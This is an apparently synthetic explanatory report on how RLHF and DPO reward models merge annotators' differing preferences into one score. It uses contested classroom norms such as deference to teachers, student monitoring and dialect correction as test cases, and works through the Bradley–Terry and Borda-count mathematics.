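# Merging varied human preferences into one reward model, and its effect on contested classroom norms

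## How preference training turns many judgements into one score

In preference training, developers of chat assistants show people pairs of answers, ask which one is better, and adjust a language model to produce more answers like the ones they chose. A language model is a program that gives a probability to every possible continuation of a text. After its first training, mostly on text from the web, it can continue a passage but does not reliably answer a question, so developers put it through further stages, called post-training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into instruction tuning on example questions and answers, preference training for style and other qualities that are hard to write down as rules, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Questions without checkable answers, such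 as how a tutor should speak to a pupil who doubts a teacher, are left largely to preference training, and the result carries over to AI tutors built on these models.

The people who compare the answers, called annotators, often disagree, sometimes because they come from communities with different ideas of how pupils and teachers should behave. The usual methods still reduce their judgements to one number per answer.

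### From one comparison to a reward model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most later accounts follow the version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT.

Suppose a pupil tells a model that her history teacher marked her argument wrong and that she thinks the teacher misread it. She asks what to do. Her message is the prompt, x. The model produces two answers. Answer A advises her to accept the correction and rewrite the paragraph, and answer B helps her draft a polite objection with evidence from the textbook. An annotator reads both and picks B. The prompt, the two answers and the annotator's label make one preference pair.

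Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, screened with a test, and had them rank four to nine answers at a time. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs. The team gathered rankings for about 33,000 prompts, and over 96% of their prompt data was in English.

Developers then train a reward model on the pairs. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r(x, y), where y is the answer. To get from choices to numbers they need an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

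P(B ≻ A | x) = exp(r(x, B)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A))

The left side is the chance that an annotator picks B over A for this prompt. The symbol σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give B a 50% chance, a one-point lead about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both leaves the probability unchanged.

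Some analyses add a factor for how reliably people pick the answer that they value more. Call it choice sharpness, η:

P(B ≻ A | x) = σ(η [r(x, B) − r(x, A)])

When η is large, the annotator almost always picks the answer they value more, and when η is near zero, the choice is close to random. The standard formula amounts to setting η to 1 for everyone. Comparisons alone cannot separate η from the scale of the scores, because doubling every score and halving η leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

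Fitting the reward model means finding the scores under which the recorded labels would have been most probable. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

L(r) = −average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the answer that won the comparison and y_l the one that lost. If the winner already leads by one point, the pair adds about 0.31 to the sum. If it trails by one point, the pair adds about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores harder in the direction of the label.

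### From the reward model to the trained assistant

The language model now under training is called the policy, π, because it acts as a rule that gives each answer a probability, π(y | x). The starting model, π₀, is the version from before this stage. Developers look for the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The average runs over prompts and over the answers that π gives to them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy π has drifted from π₀. It is the average of log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. β sets how heavily drift is penalised. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can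 collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

In practice an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (the choice of Ouyang and colleagues) generates answers, scores them and adjusts the policy in small steps. On paper the problem has an exact solution:

π_r(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. For any single prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on the policy π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π = π_r, where the divergence is zero.

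Training multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. A one-point lead multiplies B's odds against A by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues take the logarithm of the solution and solve it for the reward:

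r(x, y) = β log [π_r(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute for a language model. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between them. It cancels. Putting the remaining terms into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the policy under training in place of the ideal one, gives

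L_DPO(π) = −average of log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x)])

The score now comes from the policy itself. An answer's implicit reward is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. Training raises this reward for preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods can have different objectives when the starting model makes the answer people prefer much less likely than the alternative. If π₀ makes B a hundred times less likely than A, a one-point reward lead for B at β = 1 still leaves B about 37 times less likely. They argue that DPO's derivation relies on an unstated assumption that such cases don't occur. The algebra does not seem to need this assumption, since Z(x) cancels whatever the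 starting model is, and Yang and colleagues accept that A would also remain more likely under the optimal RLHF policy. They are more convincing when they warn that a falling DPO loss shows only that the model has moved toward people's choices from where it began, and that it may still be more likely to give the answers people rejected.

Notation differs between the papers. Ouyang and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues use β for the weight on the KL penalty, as this report does from here on. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses β for the inverse of that weight, so a larger β in its formulas means more drift. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) uses η for the strength of the penalty, but this report uses η only for choice sharpness.

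### Where the single score enters

The reward model takes a prompt and an answer as input, but not the annotator's identity. This omission is easy to miss in the notation, and most of the problems with contested norms start with it.

Suppose 100 annotators each judge the history-teacher pair once, and 60 pick B. The loss is lowest when B's score is log(60/40), or about 0.41 points, higher than A's. The same data could come from 100 people who all lean slightly toward B and would pick it six times in ten, or from 60 people who are certain of B and 40 who are equally certain of A. The formula describes only the first group, because it assumes one true score with random variation in the judgements. Halpern and colleagues say this assumption treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy readings of a common truth. They also show that, under ideal conditions, the fitted scores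 rank answers as the Borda count, a classical voting rule, would. DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, but it makes the same assumption because its loss also ignores which annotator made each judgement.

How much this matters depends on how much annotators differ. In the InstructGPT project, annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues split them into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for annotators in the training groups and 69.6% for those in the held-out group, which suggests that a single score carries over well to new annotators. But these annotators had all passed the same company's screening test and worked to the same instructions. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers, and not to any broader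 notion of human values.

*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) reports 102,960 pairwise choices by GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, across 144 scenarios. The choices were 99.78% transitive (if the model preferred A to B and B to C, it almost always preferred A to C), so a single scale describes them very well. The model's preferences differed from the experts' where the experts disagreed with one another. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, because one ordering cannot match people who disagree. The study examined a finished model, so it cannot show which training stage produced the ordering. Still, a tutor built on such a model would apply one consistent view to questions that educators dispute.

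### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreement is noise, so treating all of it as cultural conflict is also a mistake. Builders need to distinguish three sources of disagreement.

An annotator can make a mistake, such as picking one of two explanations of a fraction sum without noticing that its answer is wrong.

Annotators can disagree because the prompt is ambiguous. If a pupil writes "help me with my Macbeth essay", one annotator may think the pupil wants comments on a draft and another may think the pupil wants a draft written, so their labels can differ even though each is correct for that annotator's interpretation.

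Annotators can also disagree because they hold different values. Two annotators can understand the history-teacher prompt in the same way and make no mistakes, yet one thinks a pupil should accept what her teacher says and the other thinks arguing back is part of learning history.

Disagreements caused by a slip tend to disappear when the annotator looks again, and those caused by an ambiguous prompt tend to disappear when someone adds the missing detail. Disagreements over values remain after both checks. This test is rough because one disagreement can have several causes. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, notes that ambiguous wording can itself divide annotators along group lines. A prompt that asks for a "respectful" reply to a teacher would probably do so.

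*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has the best figures on how common each source of disagreement is. The researchers examined the individual labels behind two public datasets and found that annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then sorted samples of these pairs by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Underspecified prompts contributed to 20% and 22% respectively, and errors in the answers to 14% and 24%. The sorting required judgement, and the researchers who cross-checked it agreed only moderately (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement).

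So most disagreement in ordinary chat data is not error, which counts against treating it all as noise. Most of it is not a clash of values either. Zhang and colleagues have no category for differing values, and their closest one is probably disagreement over whether a model should refuse on safety grounds. A high disagreement rate in a tutor's training data is therefore weak evidence of cultural differences until somebody has looked at the response pairs.

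Researchers also differ on what to do once they find a clash of values. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) lists better instructions and a refined labelling scheme as remedies for subjectivity. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement that comes from personal beliefs as signal that researchers should capture and analyse. When a norm is contested, an instruction such as "prefer answers that encourage pupils to question" will raise agreement by letting whoever wrote it decide the matter.

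### What "culture" means in this research

Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2024), in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, surveyed 127 publications on language technology and arrived at a working definition of culture as the shared ideas, language and social practices that arise and change as people in a society interact. This report uses that definition, but few studies measure anything so broad. Liu and colleagues found that most work uses standard languages or country borders instead, and *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025), which itself compares four countries, calls country the most common stand-in for culture.

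Sometimes researchers replace the country's name with a value profile from a survey. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) uses answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, to score ten countries from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and pairs each country with one language. India scores 2.08 and is paired with Hindi, which leaves out a Tamil-speaking classroom in Chennai. Japan scores 4.07 and the United States 3.52, although the United States is usually considered the more individualist of the two, so the score evidently depends a good deal on which questions are included.

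These stand-ins are crude. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises one test set for putting Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label and another for treating Arabic as "Middle Eastern culture". Values also change over time, but a profile records them at a single point. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compared four language models with two decades of surveys in forty countries and found that the models understated how much values had changed. The study used two survey dimensions, which it acknowledges leave out the norms, practices and institutions that mostly make up a classroom.

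The largest difficulty is variation within countries. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) measured how closely the answers of each of 50,116 European Social Survey respondents in 30 countries matched those of ten commercial models. Country of residence alone explained between about 7% and 28% of the variation between individuals in this closeness, depending on the model. Adding 15 personal characteristics, such as education, income and religion, raised the figure to between 28% and 43%. Closeness to the models is only an indirect measure of how people's values differ from one another. Country still matters, since the gaps between countries hardly shrank when the researchers reweighted the national samples to the same social make-up. Survey researchers have disagreed about this for years, with some holding that values vary far more within nations than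 between them and others defending the nation as a strong cultural unit. The safer assumption for a tutor's developers is that a country label gives some information about a pupil's community but misses most of what distinguishes one person from another.

### The three classroom norms

A contested norm is a rule of conduct on which informed people in different communities disagree. Three of them serve as test cases.

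Deference versus critique concerns how far pupils should accept what they learn from a teacher, an elder or a set text, and how far they should question it openly. In some communities, contradicting the teacher in front of the class is rude, while in others teachers ask pupils to do it and give marks for it.

The debate over monitoring students is about how much of their screens, messages and work a school may watch, and who may see the records. Supporters cite safety and honest work, while opponents cite privacy and the effect of constant watching on trust.

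Linguistic conformity is pressure on speakers to use the standard variety of a language instead of their own. The issue comes up whenever a pupil writes in, say, African American English and a tutor has to decide whether to correct the sentence, leave it alone or explain both forms.

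## Choosing whose judgements to collect and what to record

Developers choose the annotators, the language, the available answers and the written instructions before they fit a reward model. They also decide how many people judge each pair and what to record about those people. Most of these decisions are hard to reverse once the annotators have moved on to other work.

### Who is asked

Early assistants such as InstructGPT learned from very few people. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) note in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness dataset (HH) has 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, 28 of whom supplied most of the labels. Many preference judgements still come from a very small group, sometimes inside the developer's own organisation, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*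 (2026), an overview of the field. Replacing three or four people in a pool of 28 with schoolteachers could change what the data contain about classrooms.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected judgements from a wider range of people for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The British and American samples roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and 33 smaller studies recruited people in other countries. Each participant completed a survey about their background and values, then held about six conversations with models from a set of 21: two on any topic, two on something that mattered to them, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect",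 which the software stored as a number from 1 to 100. The dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers.

No model came close to pleasing everyone. The one that American participants picked most often won only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others. Rankings also varied by region: one Mistral model rose seven places among participants in Africa, and one Llama model fell seven in Asia. These shifts are weak evidence of regional taste, because Kirk and colleagues also found that drawing random samples of 100 people changed the order of the top ten models. The evidence for differences between individuals is stronger. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked the models, in nearly the same words, whether God exists, and they still differed over the answers.

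Kirk and colleagues also tested the effect of recruitment by letting small groups drawn from the sample choose one model for everybody, then measuring how well that choice suited the rest. Smaller groups more often picked a worse model. A panel of 100 white Americans seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than a representative panel of 100, but its choice left non-white participants worse off. A developer who checked only average satisfaction would have preferred the white panel.

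Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of them at Meta, studied how much of the variation in preferences lies between countries by surveying 15,000 adults, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. Most of the answer sets varied along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, either traditional against secular-rational values or survival (economic and physical security) against self-expression (individual autonomy). Preferences varied widely within every country, and the two dimensions accounted for little variation between countries. However, the prompts asked for things like productivity tips and wedding toasts, so people in different countries may still disagree about classroom norms such as whether students may contradict a teacher.

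*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) analysed eight datasets of safety or offensiveness ratings, including PRISM. It grouped raters into cultural zones, such as Latin America, and fitted a statistical model of each rating. Adding the zone to the model improved the fit in six of the eight datasets, but explained only about 5% of the variance between raters on average. Age, gender and ethnicity together explained about the same amount.

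The 5% figure measures whether some zones are harsher overall, because the model assumes that a rater's zone shifts all of their ratings up or down by the same amount. If two zones disagree sharply about particular items, but in opposite directions, those differences could cancel out. Saakyan and colleagues found disagreement concentrated in particular items. They found that ignoring culture would lead to a safe label on roughly 10% of items that raters with one cluster of values considered unsafe.

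For a tutor, both results suggest seeking variety within countries. A developer who can afford 500 annotators would probably learn more by spreading them across regions, faiths and types of school in a few countries than by adding countries with 15 people each. The 10% figure is a reason to include people from every community that will use the tutor, since the contested norms may be among the items that split. Neither dataset contains the judgements of the children a school tutor would teach, because PRISM's participants were all over 18 and Meta's survey covered adults.

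### Which language, and which answers are on offer

HH is entirely in English, and so is 99% of PRISM. People who don't read English comfortably can't take part in such projects, which excludes many of the families that a tutor in Brazil or India would serve.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues built a second resource, Community Alignment, partly to fix this. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. Annotators chose the best of four answers to each prompt. The team supplied some of the prompts, and the annotators wrote the others. For 44% of the comparisons, annotators also explained their choice in writing. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* gives a figure of 15,000 people for the dataset, but those people took part in the survey and were not the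 annotators.

The answers offered to annotators matter as much as the choice of language. When the Meta team had 21 models answer the survey prompts in English, almost all the answers leaned secular-rational and self-expressive, but only 41% of the participants' preferences fell in that range. A set of four answers generated in the usual way from one model included a traditional answer 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Some models leaned more traditional in Hindi, so changing the language also changes the answers annotators choose from.

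To raise coverage, the team asked one model for four answers at once and told it to make them represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling because one kind of answer makes a similar one less likely in the same set. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for survival-oriented ones. They then tried to train models toward each of the four values with several methods, including DPO. Models trained on ordinary answer sets beat the originals about as often as chance, while those trained on the varied sets won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. The experiment shows that training can pick up a preference only if the answers differ on it. It doesn't show that people would notice the change, because GPT-4o both labelled the training pairs and scored the results.

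In the history-teacher example, two sampled answers might both help the pupil write an objection, one more politely than the other. An annotator who thinks the pupil should accept the correction has no way to say so, so the label will record a view about politeness.

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turns responses to an international values survey into about 500,000 synthetic preference examples representing people in 20 countries, without recruiting annotators to compare answers. Training on these examples brought models up to 27.7% closer to the target countries' value profiles than strong baselines did. In a blind test with 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan, people judged the resulting answers more representative of their national values. This is a cheap way to cover countries where no one has collected comparisons. But survey respondents supplied only the values,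 and the pipeline that generated the examples determined which classroom answer those values favour. People from the community need to check that step for a norm like deference, because two people with the same survey answers may still disagree about what a good pupil does.

### What the instructions settle in advance

Annotators usually work from written guidelines, and one line about a contested norm can change many of the labels. In the earlier example, 100 annotators split 60 to 40 for answer B (object politely) over answer A (accept the correction). Suppose the guidelines had included the sentence "Answers that encourage a pupil to contradict a teacher are unhelpful." If 90 annotators followed it and the other ten still split six to four for B, 94 people would pick A. Agreement would rise from 60% to 94%, and the fitted scores would go from a lead of 0.41 for B to a lead of about 2.75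 for A, though no annotator would have changed their mind about whether the pupil should object.

Real guidelines are rarely so blunt. Kirk and colleagues point out that feedback work often relies on technology providers' narrow specifications of high-quality language. An annotator told to "prefer the better-written answer" will probably mark down a reply in African American English, and the tutor will learn linguistic conformity even though the rule doesn't mention dialect. "Prefer the safer answer" can likewise teach the tutor to favour monitoring, if annotators take it to mean that a tutor should report whatever a pupil confides.

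PRISM gave participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good. This adds noise, since participants apply whatever standard comes to mind. Even so, they agreed closely that it was important for a model to be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed more about whether a model should reflect their values, with scores that averaged 54 and spread across the whole scale.

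This suggests writing firm instructions where people already agree, such as marking down an answer with wrong arithmetic, and leaving contested norms to the annotators' own judgement. It also counts against telling annotators to put their own views aside. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* that balanced output doesn't require each evaluator to be balanced, because balance can come from the interplay of people with clear and different positions. Their argument is philosophical and they report no experiment. It also depends on the training method, because merging everyone's judgements into one score may lose the variety that the developers recruited.

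### How many people judge each pair, and how many pairs each person judges

In HH and PRISM, one person judged each prompt. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so a difference between two countries' ratings may reflect different conversations as well as different tastes. The alternative is to show the same pairs of responses to people from every community.

Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged. Zhang, Milli and colleagues call it the first preference dataset with this kind of overlap. That claim seems too strong, since MultiPref, a 2024 dataset with 227 annotators, already had several people judging the same pair. Ten judgements per prompt is still unusually many. It is enough to show that people disagree, but not to measure the split precisely. If six of ten annotators pick B, the share in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from about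 31% to 83%. With five people from each of two communities, only a very large gap between the communities would show up.

Adding more judges per pair still doesn't show how strongly people hold their preferences. The 60-to-40 split could have come from mild leanings or from two firm camps, and the same is true of an even split on the history-teacher pair. Halpern and colleagues describe two theoretical results that both show that one comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one divided into two equal, strongly opposed camps.

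It helps to collect a second judgement from each person. For example, the team could ask about a similar pair involving a pupil who doubts her science teacher, where A again advises acceptance and B again supports questioning. The table gives the expected counts for four populations.

| The 100 annotators | First judgement | B both times | A both times | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All indifferent | 50 B, 50 A | 25 | 25 | 50 |
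| 50 always pick B, 50 always pick A | 50 B, 50 A | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Two camps of 50, each picking its own side nine times in ten | 50 B, 50 A | 41 | 41 | 18 |
| 32 always pick B, 32 always pick A, 36 indifferent | 50 B, 50 A | 41 | 41 | 18 |

The indifferent population now looks quite different from the divided ones. But the last two rows are the same, so two answers to one kind of question show that people differ but not fully how. The theoretical results make stronger assumptions, namely that each person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, such as how far it defers to the teacher, and that a known rule turns scores into choices. Under these and some further structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole mix of types in the population. Halpern and colleagues add that, in a related model, asking each person for the best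 of three answers works nearly as well. Nobody knows the right features for a classroom norm in advance, so in practice the result strongly supports asking each person twice but gives less reason to trust the exact mix estimated from their answers.

Developers who want the tutor to favour answers that everybody can live with need to know the mix of preferences behind the data. If one answer is worth 2 to every annotator and another is worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest, both average 2, but these developers would prefer the first.

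Asking each person twice adds little work, because annotators nearly always judge many pairs anyway. The median participant made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. The method needs a stable identifier that links each person's judgements, and at least two pairs per person on the same norm. Researchers would learn little about deference from 67 judgements about recipes and travel. The second pair should also differ enough from the first that people don't just repeat their earlier answer, since indifferent annotators who did so would look like two committed camps.

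Developers can also measure how strongly an annotator prefers one answer within a single judgement. PRISM does this with sliders, though Kirk and colleagues warn that such ratings are noisier than simple choices and harder to compare between people, since one person's 80 may be another's 60. Response time is easier to collect. A quick choice tends to mean that the annotator finds one answer clearly better, and a slow one that the two are close. Halpern and colleagues cite work in which response times give information about strength of preference that the label alone does not. But a choice can also be slow because an answer is long or the annotator is reading in a second language, so comparing times between language groups without correcting for reading speed would make one group look less sure of its views.

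### What cleaning removes

Before training, developers usually clean the labels. The simplest method is to keep only the majority label, the answer that most people chose when several judged the same pair. A split of 51 to 49 then produces the same training example as a split of 100 to 0. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects do this deliberately and treat the split as noise, although discarding it can change which answer ranks highest.

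Attention checks remove annotators rather than the items on which annotators disagree. Community Alignment used a training phase, attention tests and human audits of the written explanations. Attention checks exclude few people for dissenting if the test question has an undisputed answer, such as which of two replies gets 7 × 8 right.

The risk is greater when the filter infers attention from the preferences themselves. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, wanted to use the choices that ordinary chatbot users make when the software shows them two answers. Some users click at random, so Cai and Li take one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and assume that

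P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + a(μ − 1/2)

μ is the rate at which attentive people prefer the stronger model, and a is the user's attentiveness, from 0 (random clicking) to 1 (full attention). If μ is 0.7, a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time has an attentiveness of 0.5, and one who picks it half the time has an attentiveness of 0. An algorithm estimates a for each user, and the developer keeps only labels from users whose a is above a threshold.

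If the stronger model is also more likely to question teachers, pupils from a community that dislikes this might read every answer carefully and still pick that model only half the time. The formula would then give them an attentiveness of zero, and the filter would discard all their labels. Cai and Li acknowledge this ambiguity, noting that a fully attentive user with μ at 0.6 and a mostly careless one with μ at 1 both pick the stronger model 60% of the time. Their main analysis assumes one known μ for everyone. Where this assumption fails, they suggest grouping users or taking the prompts into account, which a developer can do only with the necessary records.

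Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, keep every annotator but give less weight to labels that look wrong. Their method assumes that each pair has one true preference, which an annotator reports correctly with some probability, his or her reliability. Training alternates between two steps. In the first, it estimates the chance that each label is correct:

odds that the label is correct = (odds that the current model gives to the label) × (reliability / (1 − reliability))

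In the second step, it updates the language model using these probabilities as weights, and resets each annotator's reliability to the average probability across their labels.

Suppose the model assigns B a 90% probability of being preferred, and an annotator with reliability 0.9 picks A. The odds that this label is correct are 1/9 × 9, or even, so the method treats it as 50% likely to be correct. Ordinary DPO would pull the model toward A with a strength of 0.9, which is one minus the probability the model assigned to A. Here the pull is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Repeated dissent lowers the annotator's reliability. At 0.6, the label is only 14% likely to be correct, and the pull drops to about 0.04. Below 0.5, the annotator's labels push the model away from the answers they picked.

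Cao and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, giving each of the 227 annotators a separate reliability. Their method scored 2.4 to 5.1 percentage points higher than ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges answers against reference answers. The size of the gain depended on the base model and on whether the score corrected for length. The gains persisted with a different language model as judge. A sizeable majority of annotators had high reliability, while a noticeable minority had low reliability.

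These are real gains on general chat, and some of the tail is surely careless work. In examples from the researchers' other experiments, labels with low weights were off-task or at odds with the prompt. But the benchmark produces one overall score from an automatic judge, so it could not show whether answers got worse for the people in the tail. The researchers also added random errors to the labels, and the method estimated the error rate well. That test could not show the effect on those people either, because random errors do not reflect a viewpoint, whereas a community that values deference would dissent on the same kind of pair every time. Even a preference for longer or shorter answers could count against someone, because length was the most common source of disagreement in MultiPref.

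Before applying such a method, developers can check for this by comparing how often each annotator agrees with the majority on pairs that have a right answer and on pairs about a contested norm. An annotator who often disagrees with the majority on both is probably careless, but one who disagrees only on the norm probably does so sincerely. Down-weighting that person removes the disagreement that the project worked to collect.

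### The minimum record

Few datasets keep enough information for checks like these. Saakyan and colleagues searched 1,062 candidate records for safety datasets with both demographic and geographic details about the raters, and found eight. HH has no such details, so *MixDPO* (2026) uses it as a comparison case with relatively uniform preferences. But HH may just as well contain plenty of disagreement that nobody can now trace to a group.

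For a tutor, the record should hold at least the following for each judgement:

- The prompt and every answer shown, with the model that produced each and the order on the screen.
- A tag for the norm at issue, if there is one, so that someone can later pull out all the pairs on, say, monitoring.
- The annotator's original choice or rating, including "no preference", and the time taken.
- A pseudonymous identifier that stays the same across all of that person's judgements.
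- The language of the task and the exact version of the instructions.
- Whatever cleaning did to the label: kept, dropped, outvoted or down-weighted, with the weight and the reason.

Each identifier then needs a short profile covering age, gender, education, languages and dialects spoken at home, and role (pupil, parent or teacher), all of which bear on the three norms. Saakyan and colleagues prefer to record the country where someone has lived longest or was born, rather than where they live now, because a recent migrant may not have taken on local values. They trust nationality less than country of birth, since people with two passports may report the one that earns higher pay on crowdwork sites. For classroom norms, the country where someone went to school is probably better than any of these, and recording it takes one extra question.

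Profiles this detailed can identify people, especially when stored with conversations about personal matters. PRISM's team obtained consent, replaced names with codes, searched the text for personal details and prohibited attempts to re-identify anyone, but they say that privacy risks remain. The risk is greater when the annotators are pupils, so a project may do better to store an age band and region than a birth date and school name.

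## What fitting one reward model does with disagreement

When annotators disagree, fitting one reward model ranks answers by Borda count, as if the annotators were voting in an election with the answers as candidates. An answer's Borda score is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another answer drawn from the candidates. This voting rule follows from the Bradley–Terry loss, so developers who train with that loss apply the rule without having chosen it.

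### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda count

The proof makes two idealised assumptions: that the developers know what share of annotators prefers each answer in every possible pair, and that the reward model can give any answer any score. Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the proof.

Write P(y ≻ z) for the share of annotators who prefer answer y to answer z. The pair adds this amount to the loss:

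−P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(z ≻ y) log σ(r(z) − r(y))

If r(y) goes up slightly, the amount changes at the rate

σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)

This is the share of wins against z that the scores predict for y, minus the share y actually gets. If the scores predict too few wins for y, raising r(y) lowers the loss.

At the lowest point of the loss, no small change to r(y) helps, so these differences average to zero over all the answers that y might face:

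average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y ≻ z) = Borda(y)

The average weights each z by how often it appears among the candidates, and comparing y with itself counts as a tie. The left side depends on y only through r(y), and it increases with r(y) because σ is increasing. So of any two answers, the one with the higher Borda score always has the higher fitted score.

If an answer wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as the answer's score grows and never reaches a minimum. Developers can solve this by adding a small penalty on large scores, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the ranking still follows the Borda count when they do.

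Ernst Zermelo published the central equation in 1929 in a paper on scoring tournaments. Several statisticians and mathematicians rediscovered or restated it over the next fifty years, always assuming that the results came from a Bradley–Terry model. Halpern and colleagues trace the general statement to a 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to preference training, where the assumption of one true score is least believable. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed.

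They also tested the result on artificial data in which each answer was represented by a number between 0 and 1. Answers below 0.8 were worth their own number to everybody. Answers from 0.8 upwards were worth double their number to half the population and nothing to the other half, so the average value still rose steadily from 0 to 1. The learned scores closely matched the Borda scores and differed from the averages. Under the Borda count, an answer at 0.9, which half the people love and half reject, ranks equal to one at 0.4 that everybody finds mediocre.

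A second experiment used real labels. Half of the HH comparisons came from annotators judging which answer was more helpful, and half from annotators judging which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested them on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7%, and the merged model for 25.1%. The merged model's behavior therefore matched neither set of instructions. The experiment varied instructions, not culture, but an annotator's culture is hidden context in the same way.

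### A pupil who thinks the teacher is wrong

Suppose again that a pupil tells a tutor that her teacher is wrong. The tutor now has three possible answers. It can help her object openly (C), suggest a respectful question for her to ask (M), or advise her to accept the teacher's account (D).

Of 100 invented annotators, 60 (the objection camp) rank C first, M second and D last. The other 40 (the deference camp) rank M first, D second and C last. Each annotator judges every pair, always in line with their own ranking. The last column of the table gives the shares that the fitted scores predict.

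| Pair | Objection camp (60) | Deference camp (40) | Actual result | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C against M | C | M | 60% for C | 42% for C |
| C against D | C | D | 60% for C | 78% for C |
| M against D | M | M | 100% for M | 82% for M |

The Borda scores against the other two answers are:

- C: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6
- M: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7
- D: (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2

M wins, although 60% of the annotators prefer C to it.

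Only differences between the fitted rewards matter, so we can set D's to 0. C's two predicted win rates must add up to 1.2, and M's to 1.4. The rewards that satisfy both conditions are about 1.24 for C and 1.55 for M. They give the wrong win rate for every pair, and the wrong winner for C against M. They do match each answer's average win rate, so C's predicted rates of 42% against M and 78% against D average 60%, as they should.

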